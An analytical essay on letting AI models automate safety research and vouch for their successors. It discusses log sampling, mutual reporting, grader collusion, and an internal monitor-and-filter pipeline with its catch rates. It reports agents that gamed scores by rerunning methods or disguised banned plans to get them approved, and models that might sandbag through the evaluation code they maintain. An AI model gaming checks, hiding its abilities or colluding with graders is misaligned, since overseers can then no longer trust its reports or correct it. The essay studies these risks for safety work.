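- Have a supervised model research whether to hand over, while people sample its logs to see whether it considered their objections.
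- Give models incentives to report one another's misbehaviour.

Monitoring and incentives work badly if the models are so similar that they all misbehave together. Sampling works best when people can check each part of the research separately. A saboteur could still leave out a promising line of research that nobody thinks to ask about.

When each model vouches for its successor, the risk of at least one mistake grows with the number of handovers. If each generation has an independent 3% chance of wrongly vouching for the next, the chance of at least one mistake in ten handovers is about 26% (1 − 0.97¹⁰).

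The main reply is that later models may correct earlier mistakes. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* describes a "Basin of Good Deference", in which models are aligned, wise and competent enough to make their successors more so, and the first model wouldn't have to be perfect. But the corrections have to outweigh the mistakes. A model with a slightly wrong idea of safety might carefully train its successor to have the same idea, and if all the models checking its work are copies of it, none may notice the error.

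Redwood Research tentatively estimates a more than 90% chance that AI systems could manage the risks with about a month's lead over other dangers, if the first handover is good. The analysis mostly assumes that somebody has already dealt with scheming, which is a large part of the difficulty. Redwood warns that a rushed handover would be hugely risky, and recommends handing over to models only slightly above the minimum ability required, because more capable models are more likely to scheme.

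Carlsmith gives three conditions for automating this research safely. People have to be able to evaluate the work, including work they can't test by experiment. They have to prevent scheming, or get good research even from models that scheme. And they have to provide enough time, data, computing power and staff. Carlsmith thinks people have a real chance of meeting all three conditions but could plausibly fail at any of them.

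The evaluation condition is easiest to meet when there is a clear number to improve, and somewhat harder in ordinary experimental science. It is hardest in what Carlsmith calls conceptual research, which people can evaluate only by thinking and arguing about it. A safety case is at least partly conceptual, because somebody has to combine very different kinds of evidence into one estimate of risk.

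This could make the plan circular. If developers needed a lot of AI help with conceptual research to build the first trustworthy AI researcher, that help would have to come from elsewhere. Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that they won't need it, and suggests automating experimental research first. The AI researchers could then test ways of supervising conceptual work. In one proposed test, physicists who don't know string theory would use an AI to reproduce recent results in the field that its developer had kept out of its training data. If they failed, it would be hard to argue that similar methods let people supervise research that nobody understands yet.

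### An easier case: reducing known failures

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) shows how well the experimental part of this plan can work. The team built AI researchers on Claude Opus 4.8 and asked them to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models, including deception, agreeing with a user's false beliefs, and obeying harmful requests disguised to get around safety training.

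For each kind of behaviour, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research and proposed training methods, describing each method in writing before seeing its results. They then trained the small model for about half an hour and sent it to a separate program, which scored it on three to five benchmarks. The agents never saw the test questions, and the program rejected any method that significantly damaged the model's general abilities. The score on each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that the method had achieved:

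- Share of the gap closed = (new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score)

A model that improved from 40% to 70% on a benchmark would have closed half the gap to 100%. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the share of the gap closed on each benchmark, which is zero if the score on any benchmark does not improve. This made it harder to succeed by exploiting a single test.

The agents' top methods improved the small models on all ten benchmarks that Chen and colleagues had hidden from the agents. The improvements also held when the researchers tried methods on models up to 4.7 times the size. When the agents optimised for only one benchmark, the improvement didn't carry over to other tests.

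Chen and colleagues also paid 28 experienced safety researchers to propose methods for seven of the ten failures. For each of the seven, the agents found a method that beat the best human idea, in about six hours on average. The comparison gave the agents an advantage, because each agent team could try roughly 150 methods and keep the best, while the human researchers could not revise theirs after seeing results.

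Fixed benchmarks make this a much easier case than writing a safety argument. Anyone can check Opus 4.8's claim that a method works by retraining the small model and running the benchmarks. Chen and colleagues chose these failures partly for that reason, and cite Bowkis and colleagues' concern about research where people's judgement is flawed. People had already decided what counts as deception and how to measure it. An unknown failure has no benchmark, and a failure that appears only after days of work would be too slow to test hundreds of times. There is also no agreed score for whether Model M's forty tasks represent real attacks.

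One experiment in the study came closer to the successor plan. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet had most of its alignment training. Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. With the best one, which used about 2,400 examples, the model scored 65% on an automated behaviour audit, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8.

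That is a good result for so little data, but Sonnet 5 was optimising for the same audit that produced the score. In the main experiments, Chen and colleagues had held back a version of this audit as a final test. The experiment shows that a model can help train a more capable one. It is much weaker evidence that the first model's opinion of the second's safety can be trusted, because Sonnet 5 never had to judge that.

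Chen and colleagues also found that the agents cheated in 39 of the 1,601 methods (2.4%). In most of these cases, the agent reran an unchanged method to get a better score by chance, but in eight it tried to disguise a banned plan so that a reviewer would approve it. None of the 39 became a reported result.

Opus 4.8 approved each method's code and also confirmed suspected cheating. The 2.4% therefore depends on Opus 4.8 recognising bad behaviour by other copies of itself. This matters less for the main results, because a method's performance on hidden benchmarks doesn't depend on whether the monitor is honest. A safety case that cited the 2.4% as evidence of good behaviour would have much weaker support than the main results do.

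### Models that work on their own evaluations

In the system card for Opus 4.6, Anthropic disclosed that it had used the model extensively to debug the infrastructure for the model's own evaluations, analyse the results and fix problems under time pressure. Anthropic acknowledged that a misaligned model could influence the software that measures its abilities, and that staff in a hurry may accept code changes they don't fully understand.

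The model wouldn't need bad intentions to cause harm this way. Suppose the software that tests Model M keeps freezing because some commands never finish. The developer asks M to fix it, and M adds a ten-second limit to each command. The freezing stops and an engineer approves the change, but the limit also cuts off network scans, so M now fails every task that needs one. The code would look the same whether M was hiding its ability or only fixing the problem it was given.

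Anthropic didn't think its use of Opus 4.6 created a significant risk. It gave the two reasons that open its sabotage argument: its training methods were unlikely to produce dangerous goals, and it had found no evidence of such goals in this model. An online critique, *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated*, objects that Anthropic acknowledged the circularity but didn't resolve it.

The objection is right about the second reason if Opus 4.6 worked on the tests for dangerous goals. If it worked only on tests of ability, the findings about dangerous goals could still be independent of it. The first reason isn't circular in the same way, because it rests largely on experience with earlier models. But METR doubted that Opus 4.6 was similar enough to its predecessor for that experience to be reassuring, which weakens the first reason.

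Anthropic's sabotage report on Opus 4.6 covers the related risk that the Claude models grading it will collude with it to hide misbehaviour. Anthropic says it trusts these graders mainly because people spent dozens of hours reviewing their work. In key settings, researchers chose a substantial minority of the transcripts at random or by other methods that didn't depend on the graders' scores. They saw few important misses and no signs of deliberate tampering.

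This kind of check can break the circularity, because people who choose transcripts without the grader's help can find problems it missed. But researchers read only a handful of transcripts from one of the main tests of secret sabotage, which another model had graded. Anthropic also ran a few tests in which a Claude model had the chance to overlook bad behaviour by another copy of itself. Anthropic found nothing worrying, but it relied largely on Opus 4.5 to grade those tests too. METR's objection about artificial scenarios also applied to these tests.

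Anthropic also used Claude models to monitor Claude's everyday work inside the company. At the time of the report, Opus 4.5 examined at least 10% of the code edits and commands that Claude's coding tool made for most employees, and flagged about 10,000 cases a week. Claude Sonnet 4.5 filtered out common false alarms and summarised the rest, and a researcher reviewed the summaries and about 20 full transcripts.

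In an early test, Opus 4.5 caught 91% of 187 simulated attacks. The test didn't include the Sonnet 4.5 filter, which could discard a real attack before any person saw it. If the filter kept 90% of the real attacks that reached it, the two steps together would catch about 82% (0.91 × 0.90). Planting simulated attacks at the start of the process and counting how many reach the researcher would measure the combined rate directly.

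A review like Claude's of the misalignment assessment in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report can be useful when it finds a flaw that people can confirm. If it finds none, readers learn little unless they know how often Claude finds such flaws in other reports.

Outside commentators praised Anthropic's openness about Opus 4.6 but wanted more than disclosure. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, complained that most of the system card was Claude evaluating Claude with little or no human supervision, and that outside testers had only days to work. Mowshowitz also quoted Peter Wildeford, who called for independent evaluators with real authority and wrote that "transparency is not a substitute for oversight".

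METR had more information than most outsiders. It read the unredacted sabotage report and a draft of Anthropic's internal critique, and got answers to more than two dozen questions. One answer revealed that Anthropic's experiments on secret sabotage had methodological problems and had probably overstated Opus 4.6's ability. METR therefore worried slightly less about that ability, but thought it slightly more likely that the report's other experiments had undetected problems.

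METR had also tested Opus 4.6 on software tasks of its own. Those results didn't depend on Anthropic's evaluation software, so any mistakes Opus 4.6 made while fixing that software couldn't have affected them. But they measured ability, and an outsider can't run a similar test to find out whether a model is hiding its goals.
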